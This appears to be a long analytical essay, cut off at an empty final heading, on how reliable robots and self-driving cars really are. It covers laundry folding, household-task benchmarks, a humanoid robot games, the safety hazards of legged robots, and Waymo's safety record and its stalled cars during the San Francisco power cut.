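Some of the best figures are for folding laundry, where the success rate depends heavily on the item. DYNA Robotics' robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. Physical Intelligence reports success rates of 95% on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.

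| Item | Success rate | Average attempts per failure | Chance of folding 20 without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Napkins (DYNA) | 99.4% | 167 | 89% |
| T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | 20 | 36% |
| Jeans and similar (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | 4 | 0.3% |

The last column is calculated assuming that the attempts are independent. On that assumption, a basket with twelve T-shirts and three pairs of jeans would be completed without a failure about 23% of the time. The jeans would account for more than half of the expected failures, although they are a fifth of the items.

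DYNA's robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours with about five failures, or one every five hours. If the napkins count as independent trials, the true failure rate for those napkins in that room is probably between 0.2% and 1.4%. The robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, which DYNA puts at about 60% of human speed. That implies a person would need about a minute per napkin, so either the fold was elaborate or the day included time spent on something else.

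Napkins are easier to fold than jeans, so the table doesn't show that DYNA has the better robot. Napkins are flat and much alike, while jeans are heavy and thick and have legs that have to line up. DYNA's commercial work also involves flat, similar items. Its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. A household robot would have to fold a wider range of items, because a home can't limit it to towels as a commercial laundry can.

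### Why transfer matters more than speed

Most robots in the survey are three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Those long hours nearly make up for the slower speed only at the faster end of the range. A robot needs 40% of human speed to match an eight-hour worker. At a third of human speed, it does the equivalent of 6.7 hours of human work a day, and at a tenth, two hours. Speed matters less in homes, where a robot can take all afternoon to do the laundry while people are out.

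An owner can make up for a robot's slowness by running it longer or buying a second one, but neither helps if the robot can't handle a new object. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting, and Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that it can handle other tasks or settings unless its makers show this. This limitation is often acceptable in a factory, where parts and layout can stay the same for years. A family that buys new pans or moves the furniture would have to retrain its robot.

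Robots seem to adapt more easily to new rooms than to new situations within a room. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes. In new homes, it performed almost as well as a comparison model trained in those same homes. The later π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But Rivière and Denain found no tests of how kitchen robots handle everyday changes, such as dried instead of fresh food on a plate, or a dishwasher that is nearly full instead of nearly empty.

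Broad pretraining seems to help robots. The Toyota Research Institute fine-tuned a pretrained model and compared it with models that were each trained for one task, over 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. The pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task.

π0.5 has performed worse in other groups' tests than in its maker's demonstrations. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics tested it on 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 attempts per task. π0.5 succeeded in 26.7% of attempts, and the team's own model in 57.9%. The team had an interest in its own model doing better, but even that model failed in about two in five attempts.

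*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compared several models on a cheap robot arm, and π0.5 had the highest overall success rate. The models succeeded in 70–95% of attempts at moving a pen but only 0–10% of attempts at sorting objects by color. Each rate comes from only 20 attempts, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A demonstration of the pen task alone would therefore be very misleading about what the arm could do.

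### The household test behind the 12% figure

The most widely quoted number on household robots comes from Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI. In April 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported the index's finding that robots still fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. The tests behind this number did not use physical robots.

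BEHAVIOR-1K is a set of 1,000 everyday activities that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere defined for a simulator. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge was a competition on 50 of them, which its *Call for Participation* describes as "full-length tasks in a realistic simulator." The simulated robot has two arms and a torso on a mobile base. The tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and a person steering the robot took between six and seven minutes per task on average.

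The 12% figure probably comes from the winning entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. The *Challenge Leaderboard* lists a full success rate of 12.4% on held-out tests for the Robot Learning Collective, an independent team. This was the best of 18 entries, five of which completed no tasks. The organizers also calculate a Q-score, which gives credit for each part of the goal that the robot achieves. The winner's Q-score was 0.26, so it made some progress on many tasks that it didn't finish.

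The Robot Learning Collective attributed its difficulties partly to training recordings that contained no recoveries from mistakes. The model also had trouble identifying which step of a task it had reached. A closed fridge looks the same before and after the robot puts the food away, so a model that receives only the current image can't determine which step comes next.

Tasks could be easier in simulation than in a real home because nothing wears out, the depth camera is nearly perfect, and the simulation can pause while a model computes. They could also be harder because simulated physics has its own quirks and the models get no sense of touch. The 12% is a fair measure of how well robot control software handled long tasks in late 2025, but it doesn't measure how often household robots fail.

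### From 12% to 48% in a year

The figure was also five months old when the press reported it, and it was surpassed before the year ended. The organizers of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled the number of tasks to 100 and supplied 20,000 recordings of people steering the simulated robot, 1,950 hours in total. According to the official results in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the winning team, The North Star, completed 48.2% of attempts on hidden tests. A Huawei team with the same name managed 7.6% in 2025.

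The rise from 12.4% to 48.2% may partly reflect differences between the two competitions. The time limit fell from twice the average human time to one and a half times, which should have lowered scores, but the new tasks may have been easier. The second-placed team, He and colleagues, scored 41.2% in the competition and 38.1% when they tested their system on the 50 tasks from 2025. The 2025 winner had scored 11.2% on the public version of those tasks. By this closer comparison, success rates more than tripled in a year.

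The success rate for each step probably improved less than the rate for whole tasks. If a typical task had 20 independent steps, the rise from 12.4% to 48.2% would mean that each step's success rate rose from about 90% to about 96%.

Part of the gain also came from fitting the software to the benchmark. He and colleagues started with a model that predicts future video along with the robot's movements. Trained on all 100 tasks, it completed 21.3% of attempts. Adding separate adjustments for each of 17 task groups raised this to 26.9%. The full system reached 40.9% in the team's own tests, after further work that included special adjustments for picking, placing, opening and closing, and task-specific settings. A robot doing a chore for the first time would not have these adjustments or settings.

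He and colleagues also show how much selecting the best results afterward can raise a success rate. Their 40.9% rose to 55.2% when they took the best configuration for each task from their past runs, and to 79.5% when they took the best result for each test scene. The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbid this and require a single attempt per scene. Three independent attempts at 40.9% would be enough to reach 79%, and the team had more runs than that to choose from. The failures must therefore be concentrated in the same scenes, with every version of the system failing on about a fifth of all scenes.

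Hidden tests matter for similar reasons. The team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics reported 45.4% on the public scenes for its complete system, but Anyverse's entry scored 32.0% on the official hidden tests. The team may have improved the system after the deadline, which would explain some of the gap. The system from He and colleagues scored almost the same on both the public scenes and the hidden tests.

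These results support the view that speed is a lesser problem. He and colleagues reduced their robot's average time on 60 tasks it could complete to 211 seconds, compared with 313 seconds for the people who had steered it. People work more slowly through a robot than with their own hands, so this doesn't mean the robot is faster than a person doing the chore by hand.

These results fit less well with the claim that transfer is the main bottleneck. The models had 200 recordings of every task they faced, so they needed little transfer, and the best one still failed more than half the time. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) looked at why. It comes from the Robot Learning Collective, which placed ninth in 2026 with 27.3%. The team reviewed ten tasks from both years and found that its model now did steps in the wrong order about half as often, and that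 the robot fell less. Failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate picking and placing, hadn't declined and caused roughly half of the remaining failures. This may be partly because the robot now gets far enough to reach the difficult steps.

One task, cooking bacon, did seem to fail because the model's training didn't transfer to new scenes. The 2025 model had done well at it, with a Q-score of 0.757, but the 2026 model scored zero. In seven of the ten new test scenes, the tray of bacon sat on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimeters below its position in every recording. A person would hardly notice the difference. But the model also scored zero in the other three scenes, so the lower shelf can't fully explain the failure.

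Larchenko and colleagues saw the 2026 model pick up a beetroot it had dropped and carry on, although its training data had no examples of recovery. It tried to recover more often than the 2025 model, which the team attributes to training on 100 tasks instead of 50. If that is right, broader training helps robots handle unexpected situations even without recorded examples of them.

### Learning a task without retraining

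Transfer would matter less if a robot could learn a new chore from a handful of examples, and some companies say theirs can. Sunday makes the boldest claim so far, that its robot can learn from a single example. Skild AI claims to have taught a robot to water plants with less than an hour of recordings, though it has released very little footage.

Researchers have published more detail about a different approach, in which a general-purpose language model controls the robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can study recordings of a task, write itself notes and small programs, and use them to direct a robot. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested this on 12 benchmarks. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, studying the recordings raised the model's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%.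 It also completed 37 of 100 household tasks from BEHAVIOR, with one attempt at each.

Larchenko and colleagues first let Astra practice in the simulator, where it could save a scene, try a difficult part, check the result and start again. They then gave it control of 14 tasks on which their own model was weak, and its average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their model. They had picked those tasks partly because Astra did better on them in trials, so the comparison overstates its advantage. In an earlier check on unfamiliar layouts of tasks it had practiced, Astra succeeded on only 8 of 17 first attempts, though this is impressive for a model that OpenAI didn't build to control robots.

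It is also slow and expensive. A typical episode cost tens of dollars and took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated events. The simulation paused while Astra was thinking, but a real pan on a stove would keep heating.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that the benefit of studying recordings shrank as the test tasks became less like the recorded ones. So although learning without retraining makes it easier to add a chore, the robot still needs examples of a similar one.

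After the simulations, the same study tested Astra on eight configurations of real robots. It was good at grasping objects on a table but still had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. In simulation it had often succeeded by trying again, and on one benchmark, allowing ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled its success rate. Real robots can't retry as freely, because each failed attempt takes time, wears the machine and may break something. For this reason alone, simulated success rates probably overstate what the same system would achieve in a home.

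### Humanoids in factories and the first home deliveries

Humanoid robots have had paid or trial work in factories and warehouses for some time, but it is hard to judge their reliability from the usual figures. Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) lists several. Agility Robotics's Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage bins) at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Figure 02 worked for 1,250 hours over about ten months at BMW, or around 125 hours a month. UBTech's Walker S2 reaches 30–50% of a person's productivity on selected tasks. At 40%, a robot working 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in one shift, if its batteries and joints could last that long.

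Counts of totes and hours leave out how often a person had to step in. A robot that moved 100,000 totes with ten interventions would be ready to work alone, but one that needed 10,000 interventions would need someone to watch it. DYNA's napkin run is more informative than either of the larger totals because the company reported that it had zero interventions. A robot can also run for months and still need help. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, and the company says many unusual cases required teleoperation.

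The same uncertainty surrounds 1X's Neo, the best-known humanoid for the home. 1X opened orders in late 2025 and expected to ship to American homes in 2026. By July the expected date was the end of the year, according to *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026). Buyers could pay $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month. Operators would steer the robot at first, which raised privacy concerns. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, reported that Neo was on sale but that an operator in a virtual reality headset controlled it.

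Neo's improved hardware includes new water-resistant hands with tendons, touch sensors and force control. Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that Neo still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Better hands help an operator, though, so Neo could become more useful to its owner without becoming more autonomous.

Whether Neo makes sense as a business depends on how much of the work operators do. If an operator costs $15 an hour, the whole monthly fee pays for about 33 hours, or a little over an hour a day, with nothing left to cover the cost of the robot. 1X could accept a loss for a while, since teleoperation in real homes can also provide training data. But to make money at that price, it would need robots that do most of their work without an operator.

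## Running and falling at the World Humanoid Robot Games

Humanoids that need an operator's help with chores can outrun the fastest people. The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place in Beijing from August 22 to 26, 2026, with 2,056 robots from 666 teams. In the 100-meter final, a robot named Tiangong Ultra finished in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) compared the results with those of the first Games a year earlier.

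| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 meters | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 meters | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 meters | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
| High jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | 2.45 m |

The robots jumped from a standing start, while human high jumpers take a run-up, so the last row understates the robots' advantage.

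All five finalists in the 100 meters beat Bolt's time, according to Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026), so the result was not one lucky run. The races are also better evidence than a company's video because they took place at a set time in front of a crowd, and nobody could pick the best take. The robots ran the flat races without remote control. Accounts differ on whether the rules allowed remote control in the jumps. Gil (2026), in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*, reads them as allowing it, while People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) limits that exception to the obstacle races.

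The sprinters were specialized machines. Tiangong Ultra's builders designed it for track events, with a light frame and a streamlined body. Popa (2026) notes in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that the phone maker Honor, whose robot also beat Bolt's record, lengthened the robot's legs by 10 centimeters before the Games.

The robots were worse at stopping than at running. After the final, several runners, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier. Sparks flew, staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reported that one robot had already caught fire on the opening day.

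The collisions are weaker evidence of poor control than they seem. AsiaOne's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026) puts the barrier only several meters past the finish line. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d. At the winner's average speed of 11.6 meters per second, stopping within five meters would take about 1.4 times gravity. Few soles grip a flat floor that well, so Bolt would probably have hit the barrier too. The damage is stronger evidence of the robots' limits, because a person who runs into a padded wall can usually walk away.

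### Beans, books and blocks

The robots were much slower when they had to pass a baton. Only one team completed the 4 × 100-meter relay, according to Zhang and colleagues, and Xinhua's *2026世界人形机器人运动会赛况* (2026) gives its winning time as 2 minutes 20.79 seconds. That is about 35 seconds per runner, roughly four times Tiangong Ultra's solo time. A team member said the baton exchange was one of the biggest challenges, partly because large robots could easily collide on a track 2.1 meters wide.

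The Games also had 21 events based on work, in which teams could control their robots remotely, but only for half credit. In one event, robots had five minutes to move soybeans into a container with tweezers. The third-placed robot, controlled by a student, moved 71 beans, up from 33 in qualifying about a week earlier, according to Beijing Daily's *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026). Before the Games opened, Beijing Daily had reported that another remotely controlled robot moved three.

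The winning bean picker was fully autonomous, but it was not necessarily better with tweezers than the student's robot. The student's robot picked 71 beans, which counted as 35.5 at half credit, so an autonomous robot could beat that score by picking 36.

Autonomous robots won four of the eight events for dexterous hands: picking beans, weighing powder, building with blocks and assembling with power tools. Operators wearing sensor gloves won the other four, which were connecting cables, unpacking boxes, fixing nails and opening bottles, according to *Gold Medals at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* by MANUS, which makes the gloves. Remotely controlled robots get half credit, so to win they need more than twice the raw score of the best autonomous robot. Any autonomous entrants in those four events were therefore probably far behind.

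Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, lists bricklaying among the events. No robot seems to have laid real bricks. Roberts probably means the contest with toy blocks, in which one autonomous robot built a four-layer arch in just over three minutes.

LinkerBot's robot won the power-tool event, installing 18 screws in five minutes without help. It had done poorly in qualifying because its engineers hadn't allowed for the lighting in the hall. They retrained its vision system within days, and by the final it could work even with the main lights off.

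The book-sorting event took place in a real school library. In 30 minutes, a robot had to load five returned books onto a cart, shelve two of them and find one misplaced book. Beijing Daily described a two-legged robot that dropped a book even under remote control, because its fingers couldn't get under a book lying flat on the table. A wheeled robot with suction cups loaded all five. The winning team had made a detailed map of the library in advance, according to Ziniu News, so the result is weak evidence that its robot would do as well in other libraries.

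Hands were a limitation even in the strength events. The winner of the heavier weightlifting class, for robots of 40 to 80 kilograms, lifted 16 kilograms. One of the winning robot's engineers told Beijing News that the hand's structural strength under load was the weakest point.

The best result for practical use came from Galbot, whose robot won the household event. In a fully autonomous run of more than 20 minutes, it had to organize items, handle clothes and resume its work after new instructions. However, the win doesn't show how reliably the robot can do these tasks.

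### Why running improved faster than handling objects

Robots can learn to run in a simulator, which explains this gap better than Moravec's paradox does. The paradox can't explain it, because people find both running and grasping easy. The usual method for teaching a robot to run in a simulator has four steps.

1. Engineers build a virtual copy of the robot, with the masses of its parts, the limits of its joints and the strength of its motors.

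2. A neural network controls the virtual robot and improves by reinforcement learning. It gains points for moving forward at the right speed and loses them for falling or wasting energy.

3. The computer runs thousands of copies at once. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues used this approach to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes on a single graphics processor. A virtual robot can fall a million times without breaking anything.

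4. The engineers vary the physics between runs. They make the robot a little heavier, the floor more slippery or the motors slower to respond.

The last step, called domain randomization, lets the skill transfer to a real robot. No simulator is exact, and a network trained in only one simulation learns to exploit that simulation's errors. Let ξ stand for one random choice of masses, friction and delays, and R(θ, ξ) for the total score of a network with settings θ under that physics. Training adjusts θ to maximize the average of R(θ, ξ) over many choices of ξ. If the range of choices is wide enough, it includes physics like the real robot's.

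This works well for running because running depends mostly on the robot's own body, which its makers can measure. A track is hard and flat, and it stays the same after a robot steps on it. Running also depends on contact and friction, but the feet touch only one kind of surface, and each stride gives the robot a chance to correct errors in the last one.

But simulation was already in use before 2026, so it can't explain all of the year's improvement. Han Gang, a motion-control expert at the center that built Tiangong Ultra, credited a combination of stronger joints, faster-discharging batteries, lighter materials and better control software. The robot also switched from following the lines on the track to locating itself on a map, which let it sprint at full speed.

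Handling objects is harder to simulate because the object's properties matter as much as the robot's. Suppose a robot holds a glass of mass m between two fingers, each pressing with force N. If the coefficient of friction is μ, the glass slips unless 2μN is at least mg, where g is the acceleration of gravity. A 300-gram glass needs about 3 newtons from each finger when μ is 0.5, but more than 7 when the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2. If the simulator sets μ too high, the robot will learn to grip too lightly and drop the glass.

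A grip firm enough to hold a glass crushes a paper cup, so no single grip suits every cup. Randomizing the physics therefore helps less with handling than with running, where one cautious gait may suit every floor in the range. The robot has to identify which cup it is holding, often while its own fingers block the camera's view.

Soft objects are harder still to simulate. A simulator can describe the position of a rigid box with six numbers, three for location and three for orientation. A shirt can fold in countless ways, and it rubs against itself as well as against the gripper, so small errors in the simulated stiffness or friction change where the sleeve ends up.

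Robots can still learn to handle objects in simulation. In 2019 OpenAI used heavily randomized simulations to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, although it succeeded only 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles. At the 2026 Games, Galbot's robot played tennis against the former professional Zheng Jie after millions of rounds of virtual training. Tennis suits simulation much better than laundry does, because the ball touches the racket only for an instant and its flight, though hard for a player to predict, follows fairly simple equations.

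### Why legs are a hazard

Cutting the power to a factory arm usually makes it safer, but most legged humanoids fall over without power because they have to keep moving their joints to stay balanced. There is little time to react. If a robot's weight is concentrated 0.9 meters above the floor and its joints lock while it is leaning by one degree, a simple calculation shows that the lean grows to about 30 degrees in 1.2 seconds. If the joints go limp, the knees buckle as well.

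Overheating is a common reason motors stop. Understanding AI cites a 2025 system from Stanford and Simon Fraser University in which a humanoid copied an operator's whole-body movements. The robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially when it crouched, and it shut down and collapsed if it ran for too long.

Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, has had similar trouble. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said that a year or two earlier, a G1 could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before resting for 30 to 60 minutes. By July 2026, operators could get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. The robot can therefore work 33% to 60% of the time, up from around 10%, but this is still far from a 20-hour working day. Unitree builds cheap robots, so more expensive ones may handle heat better.

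Other faults appear only after long use. Some of Agility Robotics's robots began to fall when they crouched, then worked normally once they stood up again. The company traced this to a circuit board in the leg that flexed over time, until crouching pulled a cable loose and straightening the leg pushed it back in. The fault arose only after thousands of steps, so testing new robots would not have revealed it, however many trials the company ran. The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate rises as parts wear.

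Agility's humanoids work in enclosures, away from people. The company plans to let them work outside the enclosures soon, with a system that slows or stops a robot when someone comes too close. This should prevent many collisions, but it can't help if a robot loses power beside someone, because the robot needs working legs to stop safely.

1X has instead made Neo light and compliant, so its body gives way when it hits something. Even so, the company told the Wall Street Journal that families with young children could not join its home tests planned for late 2026. These precautions show that the makers take falls seriously, but not how often falls injure people. A robot that falls once in a thousand hours would be a nuisance in an enclosure, but in a home it could seriously hurt a toddler.

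Acrobatic robots fall too. In October 2026 Unitree released a video of its new H2-X doing a flip off a platform about 4 meters high. At a live event the next day, the robot failed a side flip and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree intends the H2-X for security and emergency rescue, where a robot can't choose the surface it moves on or retry a failed move.

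### What a sprint record is evidence of

The records are good evidence that the robots have powerful joints and fast balance control, which would also help a robot carry loads or cross rough ground. Like robot dances, they are poor evidence that a robot can do useful work. Yu Chao, who runs Lumos Robotics, told reporters that running and jumping alone do not improve efficiency.

A fast humanoid also adds little to anyone's ability to cause severe harm, because a car is faster, carries more and doesn't have to balance. Even a saboteur who didn't care whether the robot survived would need it to do more than run in a straight line. Opening unfamiliar doors, using tools and recovering from surprises would matter more, and the Games gave much weaker evidence of those abilities than of running speed.

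Engineers cut the robots' 100-meter time by 60% in a year, on a task that has an exact score, is easy to practice and can be simulated accurately. Some dangerous abilities may share these features, which housework lacks. For those abilities, sprinting is a better guide than housework to how quickly robots and AI will improve.

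## Self-driving cars from first demonstration to paid service

Benjie Holson compared home robots to Waymo because self-driving cars have already gone from demonstration to public use. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project, according to the investment site Sacra, and Google's engineers were soon testing cars on public roads in California. By the autumn of 2010, the cars had completed ten routes of 100 miles each without a person taking over. These drives were demonstrations, because the engineers chose the routes and could retry each one until it worked.

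Waymo began offering paid rides in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with an employee behind the wheel. It opened fully driverless rides there to the public in October 2020, and in June 2024 it let anyone order one in San Francisco. The delay was about 11 years for one part of Phoenix and 15 years for San Francisco. Cars that can drive themselves anywhere are still not for sale.

### The forecasts of 2015 and 2016

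Many people expected a much shorter wait. Understanding AI cites four forecasts from Ford, Lyft president John Zimmer, and Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's project.

| Forecast | Deadline | Situation at the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urmson, 2015: his 11-year-old son will not need a driver's license | Late 2019 | Waymo carried passengers in part of the Phoenix area, mostly with an employee at the wheel |
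| Ford, 2016: mass production of a car without a steering wheel | 2021 | No such car; Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016: self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary |
| Lyft, 2016: driverless taxis make owning a car obsolete | 2025 | Waymo provided 15 million rides in the year |

Urmson phrased his forecast as a commitment. He was only about a year late if one driverless service in one suburb is enough to meet it, but he was wrong by a wide margin if his son had to be able to live anywhere in the country without driving. The Lyft forecasts were wrong however they are interpreted. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, including deliveries, according to TechDaily's *Waymo's Robotaxi Rides Take Off*, or roughly 900 for every Waymo ride.

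Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was ahead of Waymo for a time. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) credits it with the first regular service in the downtown of a major city, San Francisco. In October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian there, and a Cruise car then dragged her along the road. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about this and other safety problems. The crash and Cruise's poor handling of it affected the company's future more than its average performance did. GM suspended the service late in 2023 and disbanded the company in December 2024.

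### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo operated in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling every six or seven months (Oh, 2026, Sherwood News). At that pace, Waymo would have passed a million in October, in line with the target in Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). But in mid-November a spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million", according to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026). The true number of weekly rides is probably somewhat higher, because Waymo's weekly driverless mileage had grown by about 50% since the spring.

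It is also unclear whether the business can make money. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

The safety record is much stronger. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
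| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Intersections account for the largest number of avoided injury crashes. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where average drivers would have had about 404. The percentage reduction is much smaller for rear-end collisions (88 against 169), perhaps because a self-driving car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

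Waymo adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and for injury crashes that people never report to the police, but acknowledges that no comparison is perfect. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, although Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The institute's study includes minor crashes and ends earlier, so its result is compatible with Waymo's. Waymo's cars seem considerably safer than average drivers on the city streets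 where they operate.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

The evidence took so long to gather partly because human drivers rarely crash. The rule of three applies to miles as well as trials. If a car has serious crashes at a rate of λ per mile, its chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−λm), which falls to 5% when m is ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ.

The human benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or death is 0.21 per million miles. A company would therefore need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars are no worse than people. Fatal crashes are far rarer, at roughly one per 100 million miles of driving in the United States, so the same test takes about 300 million miles. If the cars have one fatal crash in that time, it takes about 474 million.

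A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 60 years to cover 300 million miles. Waymo's fleet, which drove about 6 million miles a week in November 2026, could do it in 50 weeks. But a company can only run a fleet that size if it is already serving the public. In 2024, Waymo's researchers published a comparison with human drivers based on 7.1 million driverless miles, about half of what the serious-injury test requires. By then the company had been carrying the public without drivers for more than three years. Regulators had to allow the cars on the road based on weaker evidence, such as simulations, tests with employees at the wheel, and rates of minor crashes.

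Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, where average drivers would have had 58. With three crashes, the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 0.029 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human benchmark. This is enough to show that Waymo's cars have fewer serious-injury crashes than average drivers. Waymo leaves out crashes for which it couldn't get a police report, but it would have to be missing about 40 serious ones for the upper limit to reach the human benchmark. 271 million miles is still too few to show whether its cars also have fewer fatal crashes.

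The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing it. A new version that fixes one problem could introduce another, so miles driven with earlier versions are only indirect evidence of the new version's safety.

### Rare situations, maps, permits and upkeep

Developers spent many of the years after 2010 getting cars to handle rare situations. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would meet a situation that comes up once in a million miles about once in 83 years, but Waymo's fleet now meets it about six times a week. Each such situation is rare, but there are so many of them that one or another comes up all the time. Common situations can also include rare but important details. For example, US safety agencies have been investigating Waymo's cars for illegal behavior around school buses, which human drivers know to treat differently from other buses.

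Waymo deals with part of this by having people help the cars remotely. In California, remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Without this help, Waymo's service would look much less reliable.

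Each new city also requires preparation and permission. Before launching in Germany, Waymo planned to map the streets and test its cars with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In February, Waymo (2026) announced plans for more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo. It had planned to start commercial service in London in September but had no permit by the middle of that month, according to Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city* (2026).

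Regulators can also narrow the permission they have granted. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, and within a week the company suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had resumed those rides less than four months earlier, after a previous pause. On November 19 and 20 it filed safety recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, which FutureSearch treats as the size of the entire fleet. Recalls of self-driving cars often require only a software update, but a fault in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars at once, unlike a single human driver's bad habit.

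Finally, people still have to do the small jobs that a taxi driver would do. Brooks describes gig workers who earn about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open, as well as people who clean the cars and plug them in. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars also drove 47.9% of their California miles without a rider.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law also requires of human drivers. In some cases, however, the car first sends a request to a remote worker and stays put until the worker confirms that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment.

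Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that traffic signals began to fail around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to greatly exceed their usual volume, responses slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that were counted as needing outside help, though ordinary traffic caused some of these. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The city's transportation authority reports at least 63 retrievals (SFCTA, 2026), which is consistent with that percentage. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops rather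 than cars.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at one of those signals, at least three-quarters of the crossings had none. A tester who looked only at that success rate might have called the system fairly good and missed that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

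### Why the remote helpers could not keep up

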